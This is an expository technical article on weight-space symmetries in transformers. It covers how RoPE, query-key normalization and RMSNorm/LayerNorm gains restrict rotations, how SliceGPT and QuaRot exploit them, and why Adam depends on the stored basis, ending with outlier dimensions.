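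Tran and colleagues suggest that the smaller symmetry helps explain RoPE's popularity, because with fewer redundant weights, the same number of parameters can express more functions. But in the example with 32 heads, RoPE removes redundancy from only about 1.5% of the query and key weights. Morrow also notes that RoPE's designers had a different motivation.

### What query-key normalization leaves

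Some models also normalize queries and keys. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) divided each query and key by its length within the head, so that scores became cosines. Modern models commonly use RMSNorm instead. Its usual form, given in *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), divides each vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, with a small constant added for numerical stability, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain.

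In a head without RoPE, ignoring the gains and the small constant, the score is now qᵀk divided by the lengths of q and k. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) notes that this kind of normalization makes positive rescalings of a vector indistinguishable, so we can multiply W_Q and W_K by separate positive numbers, which need not cancel. Apart from these factors, only rotations are allowed, because A must change the lengths of all queries by the same factor, and only a rotation times a number does this. The stretch in the earlier example fails because it changes the cosine from 0.71 to 0.89.

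The gains restrict the choice much further. If q̂ and k̂ are the normalized query and key before the gains, the score is a weighted sum of the products q̂ᵢk̂ᵢ, where the weight of coordinate i is its query gain times its key gain. A rotation that mixes two coordinates with different weights changes this sum, and no matrix after the gains can compensate. If all the weights differ in size, the only rotations left flip the sign of the same coordinates in both queries and keys. The coordinates can also be reordered if the gains move with them. But common implementations share one set of gains across all heads, according to *QK-Normed MLA*, so every head would need the same reordering.

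Per-coordinate gains thus architecturally privilege the coordinates of the query-key space, where Elhage and colleagues found no privileged basis in 2021. The size of the effect depends on the gains a model learns. If they stay nearly equal, a rotation changes the scores only slightly.

With both RoPE and normalization but no gains, each pair of coordinates can still rotate, but it can no longer scale separately from the others. A head with 128 coordinates then has 64 free angles and the two overall factors. Models that use gains usually apply them before the rotary rotation. If those gains are unequal, the pairs can no longer rotate freely, and with the gains held fixed, one can only flip the signs of both coordinates in a pair together.

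Some models normalize across the whole layer. *SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes this layerwise form, which computes one normalization factor from the queries of all heads together, from the headwise form described so far. Without gains, each head can still have its own rotation, since rotations don't change the total length. But scaling one head's queries would change the shared normalization factor and so affect the other heads. The queries of all heads can therefore be scaled freely only by the same amount, and the keys of all heads by another shared amount.

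### Values, and all the spaces together

RoPE and query-key normalization act only on queries and keys, so neither restricts the choice of B. *GaugeQuant* looks for rotations that make a model easier to quantize by suppressing extreme values. It rotates the value vectors but does not rotate the queries and keys, because RoPE leaves too few angles there to help. It also considers rotating the hidden neurons of an MLP block just before the second matrix, but because of the elementwise function, the model would have to perform that rotation as an extra step.

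The table below uses a model whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates. Each layer has 32 attention heads and a GELU block with 16,384 hidden neurons. Each head has 128 coordinates and its own keys and values. Where the permitted changes are continuous, the last column gives how many numbers one can choose freely.

| Space | Permitted changes of basis | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | permutations | 16,384! per block |
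| Heads as wholes | permutations | 32! per layer |
| Queries and keys, plain | any invertible matrix | 16,384 numbers per head |
| Queries and keys, with RoPE | a rotation and a scaling of each frequency pair | 128 numbers per head |
| Queries and keys, with headwise normalization (no gains) | rotations, and one positive factor each for queries and keys | 8,130 numbers per head |
| Queries and keys, with both (no gains) | a rotation of each frequency pair, and the same two factors | 66 numbers per head |
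| Values and outputs | any invertible matrix | 16,384 numbers per head |
| Residual stream, without normalization | any invertible matrix | 16,777,216 numbers for the whole model |

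## What normalization leaves of the rotation symmetry

A normalization layer stands between the residual stream and every matrix that reads from it. It keeps the vectors that enter each layer at a steady size, however large the stream grows. Because it is nonlinear, the reading matrices can no longer undo every invertible change of basis R. Two designs are common. RMSNorm, the one in Llama and Qwen models, computes

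RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε).

Here d is the number of coordinates, γᵢ is the learned gain of coordinate i, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm, the older design in GPT-2 and BERT, computes

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ)/σ + βᵢ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates and βᵢ is a learned offset. Three operations in these formulas affect rotations: dividing by the length, subtracting the mean and multiplying by the gains.

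### Length, mean and gains

Ignoring ε, RMS(x) is the length of x divided by √d. Rotation doesn't change length, so rotating before the division gives the same result as rotating after it. For example, (3, 4) has an RMS of 3.54, and dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13). Rotating (3, 4) clockwise by 45 degrees gives (4.95, 0.71), which has the same RMS, so dividing by 3.54 gives (1.4, 0.2). Rotating (0.85, 1.13) the same way also gives (1.4, 0.2).

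If R instead doubled only the first coordinate, the divisor would change by a factor that depends on the input, and no fixed matrix could correct for that. Besides rotating the stream, R can only scale all of it uniformly, and the division cancels that scaling except for the effect of ε. A rotation of 4,096 coordinates has 8,386,560 free parameters, about half of the 16,777,216 available without normalization.

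Subtracting the mean multiplies the vector by the centring matrix M = I − **1**\***1**ᵀ/d, where **1** is the vector whose entries are all 1. This removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction. For example, (1, 2, 6) has mean 3 and becomes (−2, −1, 3). If R turned some other direction into the all-ones direction, LayerNorm would delete information that the original network uses, and no later matrix could restore it. R must therefore map the all-ones direction to itself or its opposite. This restricts R only slightly. With 4,096 coordinates, R still has 8,382,465 free parameters. Because all coordinates contribute equally to the all-ones direction, mean subtraction does not single out any coordinate axis.

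The gains do single out the axes. Let D be the diagonal matrix of gains and n the vector after division, so that the layer outputs Dn. Rotating the stream by Q changes the vector after division to Qn. To output QDn, the rotated original output, the layer would have to multiply Qn by QDQᵀ. With gains (1, 2) and the 45-degree rotation, QDQᵀ has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). A normalization layer stores only one gain per coordinate, so it cannot represent the two off-diagonal entries of 0.5.

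### Folding the gains into the next matrix

Folding moves the gains into W_in, the matrix that multiplies the layer's output. Since W_in(Dn) = (W_in D)n, one can store W_in D in place of W_in and set every gain to 1. Folding also moves an offset β into the next layer's bias, as W_in β.

For example, suppose a hidden neuron has reading weights (1, 1), the gains are (1, 2), and the vector after division is (0.85, 1.13). The gains turn this vector into (0.85, 2.26), so the neuron's input is 3.11. After folding, the reading weights are (1, 2), and the input is still 3.11. The 45-degree rotation now preserves the input, because it turns the weights into (2.12, 0.71) and the vector into (1.4, 0.2), which again give 3.11.

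Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that any rotation of the stream preserves the output of an RMSNorm transformer without gains. To extend this result to LayerNorm, they rewrote it as

LayerNorm(x) = √d · D · Mx/‖Mx‖ + β,

where ‖Mx‖ is the length of Mx. This is RMSNorm applied to a centred vector, followed by an offset. The gains fold forward into the next reading matrix. The centring matrix folds backward into everything that writes to the stream, so the embedding E becomes ME and each output matrix W_out becomes MW_out. The stream is the sum of these writes. If each has mean zero, so does the stream, and there is no mean left to subtract. The folded model no longer carries the original stream's mean, but every layer of the original subtracted that mean before reading. After this conversion, a LayerNorm model admits every rotation too.

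SliceGPT uses this freedom to make models smaller. It rotates the stream to its principal components, the directions ordered by how much of the activations' size they account for, and deletes the last ones along with the matching rows and columns of the weights. Because the principal components differed between layers, Ashkboos and colleagues gave each block its own rotation and added a matrix to the path that carries the stream past each block, to convert from one basis to the next. After they removed 25% of Llama-2 70B, it kept 96% of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks, or 99% after brief further training. They had first tried deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norms, but a few deletions raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) into the thousands. The directions that can be removed with little loss of accuracy therefore seem to be mixtures of many coordinates.

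*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used the same symmetry for quantization. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a few outlier coordinates force wide gaps between the values available for all the others. QuaRot first folds the gains and then rotates the stream with a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. This spreads each coordinate evenly over all of them. In four dimensions, for example, it turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into four entries of size 4. The stream's rotation merges into the stored weights and adds no computation when the model runs, but QuaRot also rotates some vectors inside the blocks, which does add computation. With weights, activations and cached keys and values all in 4 bits, Llama-2 70B kept 99% of its accuracy.

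Rotations that are equivalent in exact arithmetic can give different results after quantization, because rounding acts on each coordinate separately, like an elementwise nonlinearity. Ashkboos and colleagues found that randomized Hadamard matrices worked better than random rotations. According to *DFRot* (2024), two later methods, SpinQuant and OSTQuant, improved results significantly by optimizing the rotation. *DFRot* also compares rotation with rescaling coordinates one by one, which reduces outliers in the activations only by moving them into the weights.

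### Which changes are possible with the gains in place

Sweeney studies the symmetry that remains without folding the gains. His theorem concerns changes of basis G for which every normalization layer can still store one gain per coordinate and output G times its original output. The matrices that read from and write to the stream then change just as they would without normalization.

For RMSNorm models, the rotations that meet this condition are exactly the signed permutations, provided that no two coordinates have equal gains in every normalization layer. The proof compares matrix entries. If D′ holds a layer's new gains, then GDn = D′Gn for every n, so GD = D′G. For the entry in row i and column j, this means

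gᵢⱼγⱼ = γ′ᵢgᵢⱼ.

Wherever gᵢⱼ is not zero, γⱼ must therefore equal γ′ᵢ. If row i had nonzero entries in columns j and k, then γⱼ and γₖ would be equal in every normalization layer, because all the layers share the same G. A single layer in which the two gains differ rules this out. Each row of G thus has only one nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1 because G is orthogonal.

Conversely, every signed permutation works. The gains move with their coordinates but keep their signs, because the activations already carry the sign flips.

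LayerNorm models admit only the signed permutations that flip all signs or none, because flipping only some signs before centring gives a different result from flipping them afterwards. For example, centring (1, 2, 6) gives (−2, −1, 3), and then flipping the third sign gives (−2, −1, −3). Flipping the third sign first gives (1, 2, −6), which has mean −1 and becomes (2, 3, −5) after centring. Flipping all signs also flips the mean, so the two orders agree, as long as the learned offsets change sign too. A stream with d coordinates therefore has 2ᵈ·d! admissible signed permutations in an RMSNorm model but only 2·d! in a LayerNorm model. Methods that match coordinates between two networks by searching over permutations alone will miss sign flips in RMSNorm models.

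Sweeney checked the condition on the gains in five trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B, SmolLM2-360M and TinyLlama-1.1B. Individual layers had ties involving up to 345 coordinates, but no two coordinates had equal gains throughout a model. The gains usually all equal 1 at the start of training, so every rotation of an RMSNorm model's stream is admissible until training makes the gains differ.

The theorem also excludes the 45-degree rotation of two coordinates whether their gains differ slightly or greatly. For gains 1 and 1.01, the rotation requires off-diagonal entries of only 0.005, compared with 0.5 for gains 1 and 2. Ignoring the 0.005 entries might hardly change the output. Because the theorem excludes the rotation in both cases, it does not measure how strongly a model's gains favour the axes.

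### Why both descriptions are right

The claim that the residual stream has no privileged basis is compatible with a theorem that allows only signed permutations, because the claim applies to the folded form of a network and the theorem applies to the form in which the network is usually stored. Both forms compute the same function. Theus and colleagues use both descriptions in one paper. They list LayerNorm as a component with only permutation-like symmetries, but they use a general rotation to align the residual streams of GPT-2 models after moving the centring and the gains into neighbouring matrices.

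The gains can also be moved back out of the reading weights after the rotation. In the example above, the rotated neuron had reading weights (2.12, 0.71). Dividing these by the original gains gives (2.12, 0.35), and the gains (1, 2) can then be restored to the normalization layer. The layer outputs (1.4, 0.4), and the neuron's input is still 3.11. In general, if no gain is zero, changing W_in to W_in DQᵀD⁻¹ allows any rotation Q of an RMSNorm stream without changing the gains. Sweeney's theorem excludes this change because the layer's output is no longer the rotated version of the original output, so he notes that the theorem does not cover every way in which two sets of weights can compute the same function.

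Per-coordinate gains on the residual stream do not usually give it an architecturally privileged basis, because a learned matrix follows the gains and can compensate for a rotation. The gains in query-key normalization do privilege the basis of the queries and keys, because a head computes its score directly from the normalized vectors, with no learned matrix in between.

There are two exceptions. Some models use one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding. That matrix can change only by the rotation, so it can't also absorb the final layer's gains. If those gains are all different, only signed permutations remain. One can still fold the gains, but the model then needs two separate matrices. Other models, such as BERT, normalize the stream itself after each addition. The scaled vector then also continues along the stream, where no matrix can absorb the gains, so gains of different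 sizes restrict the rotations there too.

Even where every rotation is possible, the basis in which the weights are stored matters to anyone who works with individual coordinates. Sweeney proves that signed permutations are the only rotations that turn every edit of selected coordinates into an edit of equally many coordinates. For example, a signed permutation can turn setting coordinate 17 to zero into setting coordinate 203 to zero, while a general rotation turns it into removing a direction spread over all coordinates.

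Sweeney also listed the ten most influential residual coordinates in each of four language models, scoring each coordinate by its activation times the gradient of the output. After a random admissible relabeling, the new lists shared no indices with the old ones, as expected when ten coordinates are placed at random among thousands. Mapping the indices back through the known relabeling recovered all ten. A general rotation would leave no corresponding list to recover.

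### Numerical checks

Computer arithmetic has limited precision, so applying even an exact symmetry changes a model's output slightly. Sweeney applied random relabelings to several models and recorded the largest change in any logit. Logits are the scores a model outputs for the possible next tokens or, in an image classifier, the possible classes. He used a small fixed set of inputs, such as five short prompts for the language models.

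| Model | Normalization | Change | Largest logit change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.000128 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.000101 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.000086 |
| T5-small | RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.000076 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.000074 |
| BERT-base | LayerNorm | permutation | 0.000023 |
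| ViT-B/16 (images) | LayerNorm | permutation | 0.000004 |
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm | independent sign flips | 105.8 |
| TinyLlama with added output biases | RMSNorm | signed permutation, biases left unchanged | 10.1 |

The forbidden sign flips on GPT-2 changed a logit about 800,000 times as much as the worst admissible relabeling did. The test in the last row used an admissible relabeling but did not apply it to the biases that write to the stream. That test failed, which confirms that a symmetry must include every write. Neither failed test used a rotation that mixes coordinates, so only the proof excludes such rotations.

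The rotations that Elhage and colleagues applied to their trained model mixed coordinates but barely changed its loss. The model's normalization did not subtract the mean and had only one gain α per layer, so D = αI and QDQᵀ = αI for every rotation Q. In exact arithmetic, rotating this model could not change its output, so the experiment tested only the effect of rounding. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that limited precision might favour the stored axes. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses digits, so a network might do better to keep large and small features in separate coordinates.

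The loss barely changed, which shows that rounding in the forward pass gives the stored axes no meaningful advantage in this model. The model also trained as well with the simplified normalization as with standard LayerNorm, so it did not need mean subtraction or separate gains.

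## How the Adam optimizer singles out coordinates during training

Neither normalization nor rounding in the forward pass explains the heavy-tailed residual coordinates in the model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained. That leaves the training procedure, especially the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, works the same way in every basis, but Adam, the usual choice for language models, scales the update to each weight separately, so its updates depend on the basis.

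### Gradient descent from rotated weights

Let w be a single long vector of all the network's weights, and let L(w) be the loss. The gradient g = ∇L(w) lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of it:

w_new = w − ηg,

where η is the learning rate. Now let R be a rotation of the weight vector that never changes the loss, so L(Rw) = L(w) for every w. Rotating the residual stream is an example if the normalization permits it. It multiplies each matrix that touches the stream by an orthogonal matrix on one side, which preserves the sum of the squared weights, so it also rotates the long vector. By the chain rule, the gradient turns with the weights: ∇L(Rw) = R∇L(w). A step that starts from Rw therefore ends at

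Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg),

which is the rotated copy of the original step. The same holds for every later step, so the two runs follow rotated copies of one path. An optimizer with this property is rotation-equivariant. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, prove it for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a random batch of data, provided both runs use the same batches. They add that it also holds with momentum, which replaces the gradient by a running sum of past gradients.

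If each weight matrix starts with independent Gaussian entries of equal variance, w and its rotated copy Rw are equally likely starting points. Because gradient descent is equivariant under rotation, a trained network and its rotated copy are then equally likely results, so a residual coordinate is no more likely to have extreme values than a random direction. Separate normalization gains for each coordinate can break this guarantee, but the model of Elhage, Lasenby and Olah had none.

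### One Adam step in two bases

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. With all operations applied entry by entry, a step is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

Typical values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and ε is a tiny constant. Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them at step t by dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. The hats mark the corrected values. Dividing by √v̂ gives each weight its own step size, so weights with small gradients can move as fast as those with large gradients.

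At the first step, m̂ is g and v̂ is g², so the update is g/(|g| + ε), which is close to the sign of each entry. If there are two weights and the gradient is (3, 1), Adam subtracts η(1, 1) from the weights. If we first rotate the weights clockwise by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41) and Adam subtracts η(1, −1). Rotating this step back gives η(1.41, 0).

| Optimizer | Direction in the stored basis | Direction after rotating, stepping and rotating back |
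|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

The two Adam runs start from equivalent weights but move in directions 45 degrees apart, which proves that Adam is not rotation-equivariant. This happens because Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring does not commute with rotation. For example, squaring the entries of (3, 1) gives (9, 1), which rotates to (7.07, −5.66), but rotating (3, 1) first and then squaring gives (8, 2). ReLU in an MLP block also does not commute with rotation, and squaring ties Adam's steps to individual coordinates in the same way.

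Signed permutations do not cause this problem. Entries can be reordered before or after squaring with the same result, and squaring removes any sign flips. The running average of the gradient keeps the flips, so the update flips with the weights. For example, the signed permutation that sends (3, 4) to (−4, 3) turns the gradient (3, 1) into (−1, 3). Adam moves along (−1, 1), and undoing the permutation gives (1, 1), as in the original run. Sweeney found that signed permutations also preserve an RMSNorm model with unequal gains left in place.

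### Sorting the optimizers

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives a criterion for which optimizers are equivariant. The setting is a model that depends on two matrices U and V only through the product UVᵀ, as an attention score does on the query and key matrices. Multiplying both factors on the right by the same orthogonal matrix Q leaves the model unchanged and turns the gradient G of either factor into GQ. An update rule Φ that uses only the current gradient is therefore equivariant if Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q for all G and Q. Singh shows that this is true exactly when

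Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G

for some matrix H that depends only on GGᵀ. The entries of GGᵀ are the dot products between rows of G, which a rotation leaves alone. Such a rule can add and rescale whole rows of the gradient, but it cannot treat the entries within a row differently. A fixed nonlinear function of each entry never has this form if the rows have two or more entries, and the first steps of Adam, RMSProp and Lion are functions of this kind.

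Some optimizers take the steepest step of a given size, but they measure size differently. If rotating a step never changes its size, the optimizer is equivariant to rotation. This is true of gradient descent, which measures size by ordinary length. It is also true of Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, which uses the largest singular value, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The measure associated with Adam is the largest absolute entry, which rotation can change. For example, it is 3 for (3, 1) but 2.83 after the 45-degree rotation.

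Singh used nine optimizers to recover a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random linear measurements, using a product of two 40 × 40 factors. Infinitely many products fit the measurements exactly, so the optimizer determines which one training finds. The error below is the distance from the hidden matrix relative to that matrix's size, averaged over three seeds.

| Optimizer | How it scales the gradient | Rotation-equivariant | Error |
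|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | sets all nonzero singular values to 1 | yes | 0.00 |
| Gradient descent | one factor for everything | yes | 0.13 |
| Single-scale Adam | one running mean of all squared entries | yes | 0.20 |
| Shampoo | matrices built from past GGᵀ and GᵀG | yes | 0.29 |
| Lion | sign of each entry | no | 0.42 |
| Signum | sign of each entry | no | 0.45 |
| RMSProp | running mean square of each entry | no | 0.53 |
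| Adafactor | mean squares of rows and columns | no | 0.54 |
| Adam | running mean square of each entry | no | 0.57 |

The two groups did not overlap for any seed, but equivariance alone does not guarantee a good solution. On larger problems, Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of five sizes, and Signum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate decayed slowly enough. Singh also tested a version of Adam that shares one scale across each row of a factor. It is equivariant but still gives rows different step sizes, and it closed only about 30% of the gap between Adam and single-scale Adam. Most of Adam's disadvantage on this task therefore comes from uneven step sizes and would remain even if they respected the symmetry.

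Muon's entry in the table needs a qualification for transformers, because practitioners usually apply Muon only to the matrices inside the layers and train the embedding and unembedding with Adam. This combination is still equivariant to rotations of a head's queries and keys, since they leave the embedding and unembedding unchanged, but it is not equivariant to rotations of the residual stream, which change both.

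### Two identical copies under Adam

To see whether the difference matters in a transformer, Singh trained pairs of models that computed the same function at the start. The model had 2 layers with 4 heads each and learned addition modulo 47. Its heads had no biases and no query-key normalization, so rotating a head's queries and keys together left the model's function exactly unchanged. In one copy, Singh rotated each head's query and key matrices by a random orthogonal matrix. Both copies then saw the same data in the same order. As a control for rounding, another pair differed only by random noise of size 10⁻⁷ in the weights. The table gives the relative distance between the two copies' outputs.

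| Optimizer | Difference at the start | Distance after 1 step | Distance after 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | rotated heads | 0.0036 | 0.77 |
| Adam | noise | 0.0000003 | 0.000016 |
| SGD | rotated heads | 0.0000003 | 0.00002 |
| Single-scale Adam | rotated heads | 0.0000002 | 0.000004 |
| Muon | rotated heads | 0.0000002 | 0.85 |
| Muon | noise | 0.0000003 | 0.87 |

The rotated copies trained with Adam separated at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as the noisy copies. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. Rotating a head's coordinates does not change these products, so the copies had learned different attention patterns. Muon's rotated copies also ended far apart, but so did its noisy copies, which suggests that the separation came from rounding errors that grew during training.

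Copies trained with Adam can reach different solutions of similar quality. Their validation accuracies differed by at most 0.23 percentage points, and two copies trained on text reached losses of 1.579 and 1.585. However, they were harder to combine. Singh found the rotation that best aligned two copies trained on text, then averaged their weights, and the resulting model's loss was 0.052 nats higher than the average of the two copies' losses. Averaging did not raise the loss for copies trained with the equivariant optimizers, or for Adam's copies that had shared a short first stretch of training.

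A smaller learning rate does not remove the dependence on the basis. It shortens the step in the worked example but leaves its direction at (1, 1). Singh checked this by filling in missing entries in satellite and aerial images that record many wavelengths per pixel. As the learning rate fell, single-scale Adam's solution approached that of gradient descent. Adam's solution stopped getting closer at a distance hundreds to thousands of times larger than the distance between the solutions of two gradient descent runs with different learning rates.

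None of these experiments rotated the residual stream, but the argument also applies to any model whose normalization permits such rotations. Copies of such a model with rotated streams should therefore also diverge when trained with Adam.

### How much Adam gains from the stored basis

Adam usually trains transformers much faster than SGD does. Two groups ran Adam in a different basis to test whether this advantage depends on the basis. Maes and colleagues computed the gradient as usual, rotated it, passed it to Adam, and rotated the resulting step back before applying it. A full rotation matrix for millions of weights would be far too large, so they combined rotations of small blocks with permutations that mixed the blocks.

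Rotating all weights together slowed the training of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters by 16% and that of an image transformer with 22 million parameters by 96%. It barely affected the convolutional classifier ResNet-50. This fits the older observation that SGD is competitive with Adam on ResNets, since a rotation should do little harm if Adam benefits little from the stored basis there.

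*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) compares ordinary Adam with Adam run in a randomly rotated basis and with AdaSGD, a form of Adam that uses one step size for all coordinates. On GPT-2, ordinary Adam was fastest and rotated Adam was slowest. Separate step sizes for each coordinate are therefore useful only in a suitable basis.

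It is less clear why the stored basis suits Adam. Xie and colleagues add up the absolute values of the entries in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. They show that a smaller sum gives a better guarantee on Adam's speed. For example, a Hessian with 4 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a sum of 4. After a 45-degree rotation all four entries have size 2, so the sum is 8, although the curvature of the surface is the same. In their experiments the sum rose when rotation slowed Adam down. Maes and colleagues tested several proposed explanations of this kind and found that none fully accounted for Adam's behaviour, though a closely related measure of smoothness looked promising. An older explanation, based on a bound on the largest entry of the gradient, wrongly implies that rotation should make training easier,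 since a global rotation reduced that entry from 0.883 to 0.015 in a trained GPT-2.

Maes and colleagues also tried narrower rotations. Mixing only the weights that lead into the same neuron did no significant harm, while mixing the weights that lead out of the same neuron slowed training. Mixing all the weights in a layer was worse, and mixing weights across all layers was worse still.

These slowdowns do not measure how much Adam benefits from the stored basis of the residual stream, because a global rotation mixes weights from different layers. Such mixing is not a symmetry of the network, so it changes the optimization problem. If the model's normalization permits it, rotating the residual stream alone leaves the loss unchanged and turns one random initialization into another that is equally likely, so Adam must train equally well on average with or without the rotation. Before training,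 the loss does not favor the stored residual coordinates, and Adam singles them out only because it computes its averages in those coordinates.

### Optimizers that choose their own basis

The stored basis is not the best one for Adam either. When Maes and colleagues used the singular vectors of each layer's gradient as axes and updated them every 200 steps, GPT-2 trained faster than in the stored basis. Gong and colleagues develop this idea into a general method called ARO. For a weight matrix with gradient G, it makes the step

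ΔW = −η R f(RᵀG),

where f is an entrywise or row-by-row rule such as Adam's and R is a rotation chosen afresh at each step. They show that simplified versions of three existing optimizers, SOAP, SPlus and Muon, have this form, with the eigenvectors of GGᵀ as the columns of R.

This choice can restore equivariance. Suppose the gradient is again (3, 1) and f takes the sign of each entry. One eigenvector of GGᵀ points along (3, 1) and the other is at right angles to it. In these axes the gradient is (3.16, 0), so the step is (1, 0). Rotating it back gives (0.95, 0.32), which points along (3, 1). If we rotate the weights first, the eigenvectors rotate with the gradient, and so does the step. The order and signs of the eigenvectors are arbitrary, but they don't affect the step because f commutes with signed permutations.

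ARO replaces the eigenvectors with a rotation that depends on f and on the previous step's rotation. Gong and colleagues tested it on models with up to 8 billion active parameters and found that it trained them 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as AdamW, the standard version of Adam with weight decay, and 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast as Muon. They connect this to the residual stream's rotation symmetry. If a rotation leaves the loss unchanged, the optimizer can rotate the weights to where f makes the most progress, take a step, and rotate back. They also report that sharing rotations across layers, as the exact symmetry requires, can improve performance and save computation.

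### Biases that break attention's symmetry

Another approach is to keep the optimizer and change the architecture so that it singles out a direction. In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) add random biases to the queries and values of each head, drawing new ones for every batch instead of training them. Learned biases would not work, because they could rotate along with the weights and restore the symmetry.

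Their motivation was an optimizer called Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which treats the weights as a particle moving without friction. When the loss has a rotation symmetry, it exerts no force along certain circular paths, so a particle that starts circling keeps circling. The energy in this motion is unavailable for lowering the loss.

Silverstein and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 500 million tokens. The table gives the best validation loss from two seeds.

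| Optimizer | Without the biases | With the biases |
|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| SGD with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |

The three optimizers that at least approximately respect the rotation symmetry improved, while AdamW, which already breaks it, got worse. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from only two seeds. The benefit also depends on the MLP blocks, which in these models used PReLU, a version of ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs. With GELU, ECD's average improvement shrank from 0.49 to 0.03.

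The biases are also a clear example of training using a direction that the architecture singles out. The query bias had a mean of 0.5 in every coordinate, and a key pointing in that direction receives more attention whatever the query contains. In ECD models with both biases, the keys of the best-aligned tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.73 with the mean bias, compared with 0.49 in models without biases. Heads tended to strengthen attention to words that begin sentences and weaken attention to garbled characters. The preferred direction is a diagonal of the query-key space, so alignment with it would not appear as a few large coordinates.

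### From dependence on the basis to large coordinates

Unlike gradient descent, Adam allows the stored residual coordinates to become different from random directions, but this doesn't imply that a few of them should become enormous. Adam's symmetries are signed permutations, which map coordinate axes to coordinate axes and diagonals such as (1, 1, …, 1) to diagonals, so they allow alignment with either.

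Adam's first step works against singling out coordinates. It changes all the weights with which a neuron writes to the stream by nearly the same amount, so the change contributes about equally to every coordinate. Activations made up of such contributions would have lighter tails in this basis than in a random one. Adam can also move farther along a diagonal than along a single coordinate. If each of 4,096 weights moves by η, the vector moves by 64η, compared with η if only one weight moves.

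Later steps could have the opposite effect because m and v average over many batches. Suppose two weights both have an average gradient of 0.1, but the first weight's gradient is the same on every batch while the second's varies with a standard deviation of 1. Gradient descent moves both at the same average speed. Under Adam, the ratio of m to √v is about 1 for the steady weight and averages about 0.1 for the noisy one, so the steady weight moves ten times as fast. If the gradients for a few residual coordinates happened to be steadier than the rest, Adam could turn a small initial difference into a large one. Maes and colleagues found that v varied more between weights in the stored basis than after a global rotation. But they pooled weights from the whole model, so the finding doesn't show that residual coordinates differ in this way.

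Large values may also arise because they are useful to the network, but that would explain only the size of the vector, not why it lies along a coordinate axis. One very large coordinate raises the RMS of the stream, so normalization shrinks all the other coordinates, which could reduce the input to a layer. A large vector in any other direction would raise the RMS just as much. Separate gains could favour an axis, since a small gain can shrink one large coordinate before a layer reads it, but heavy tails also appeared in the model without separate gains. Training with SGD, Muon or OrthoAdam (which runs Adam in a rotated basis) can test whether the outliers depend on the optimizer, but explaining their size also requires understanding how differences between coordinates build up over many steps.

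## Outlier dimensions and the experiments on their cause

An outlier dimension is a residual coordinate that is far larger than the others across many inputs. Engineers who compress language models encountered these dimensions before anyone connected them with the optimizer. The first reports concerned BERT. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) says that early studies attributed the outliers to LayerNorm, because some of its gains and offsets had become outliers during training. In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues published LLM.int8(), a method for running large models in 8-bit arithmetic. They found that a few residual coordinates in large transformers had values up to 20 times as large as any other coordinate, and their method keeps these few at higher precision.

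Trained models depend on these dimensions. Setting them to zero raised the perplexity of Dettmers's models several times over, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates made almost no difference. In several more recent models, the outlier dimensions work through the unembedding matrix and mainly help to predict frequent tokens. But a model that relies on outlier dimensions may have been able to learn equally well without them. A reader's comment on *basic facts about language model internals 1* notes that LLM.int8() treats the outliers as essential to performance above 2.7 billion parameters, whereas the developers of GLM-130B reported no outliers. Several of the experiments below also produced models without outliers that predict text equally well.

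### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

A massive activation is a huge value that appears on only a few tokens, usually the first token of a text or a delimiter. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes massive activations from outlier dimensions, which are large at most positions, and cites growing evidence that the two have different mechanisms.

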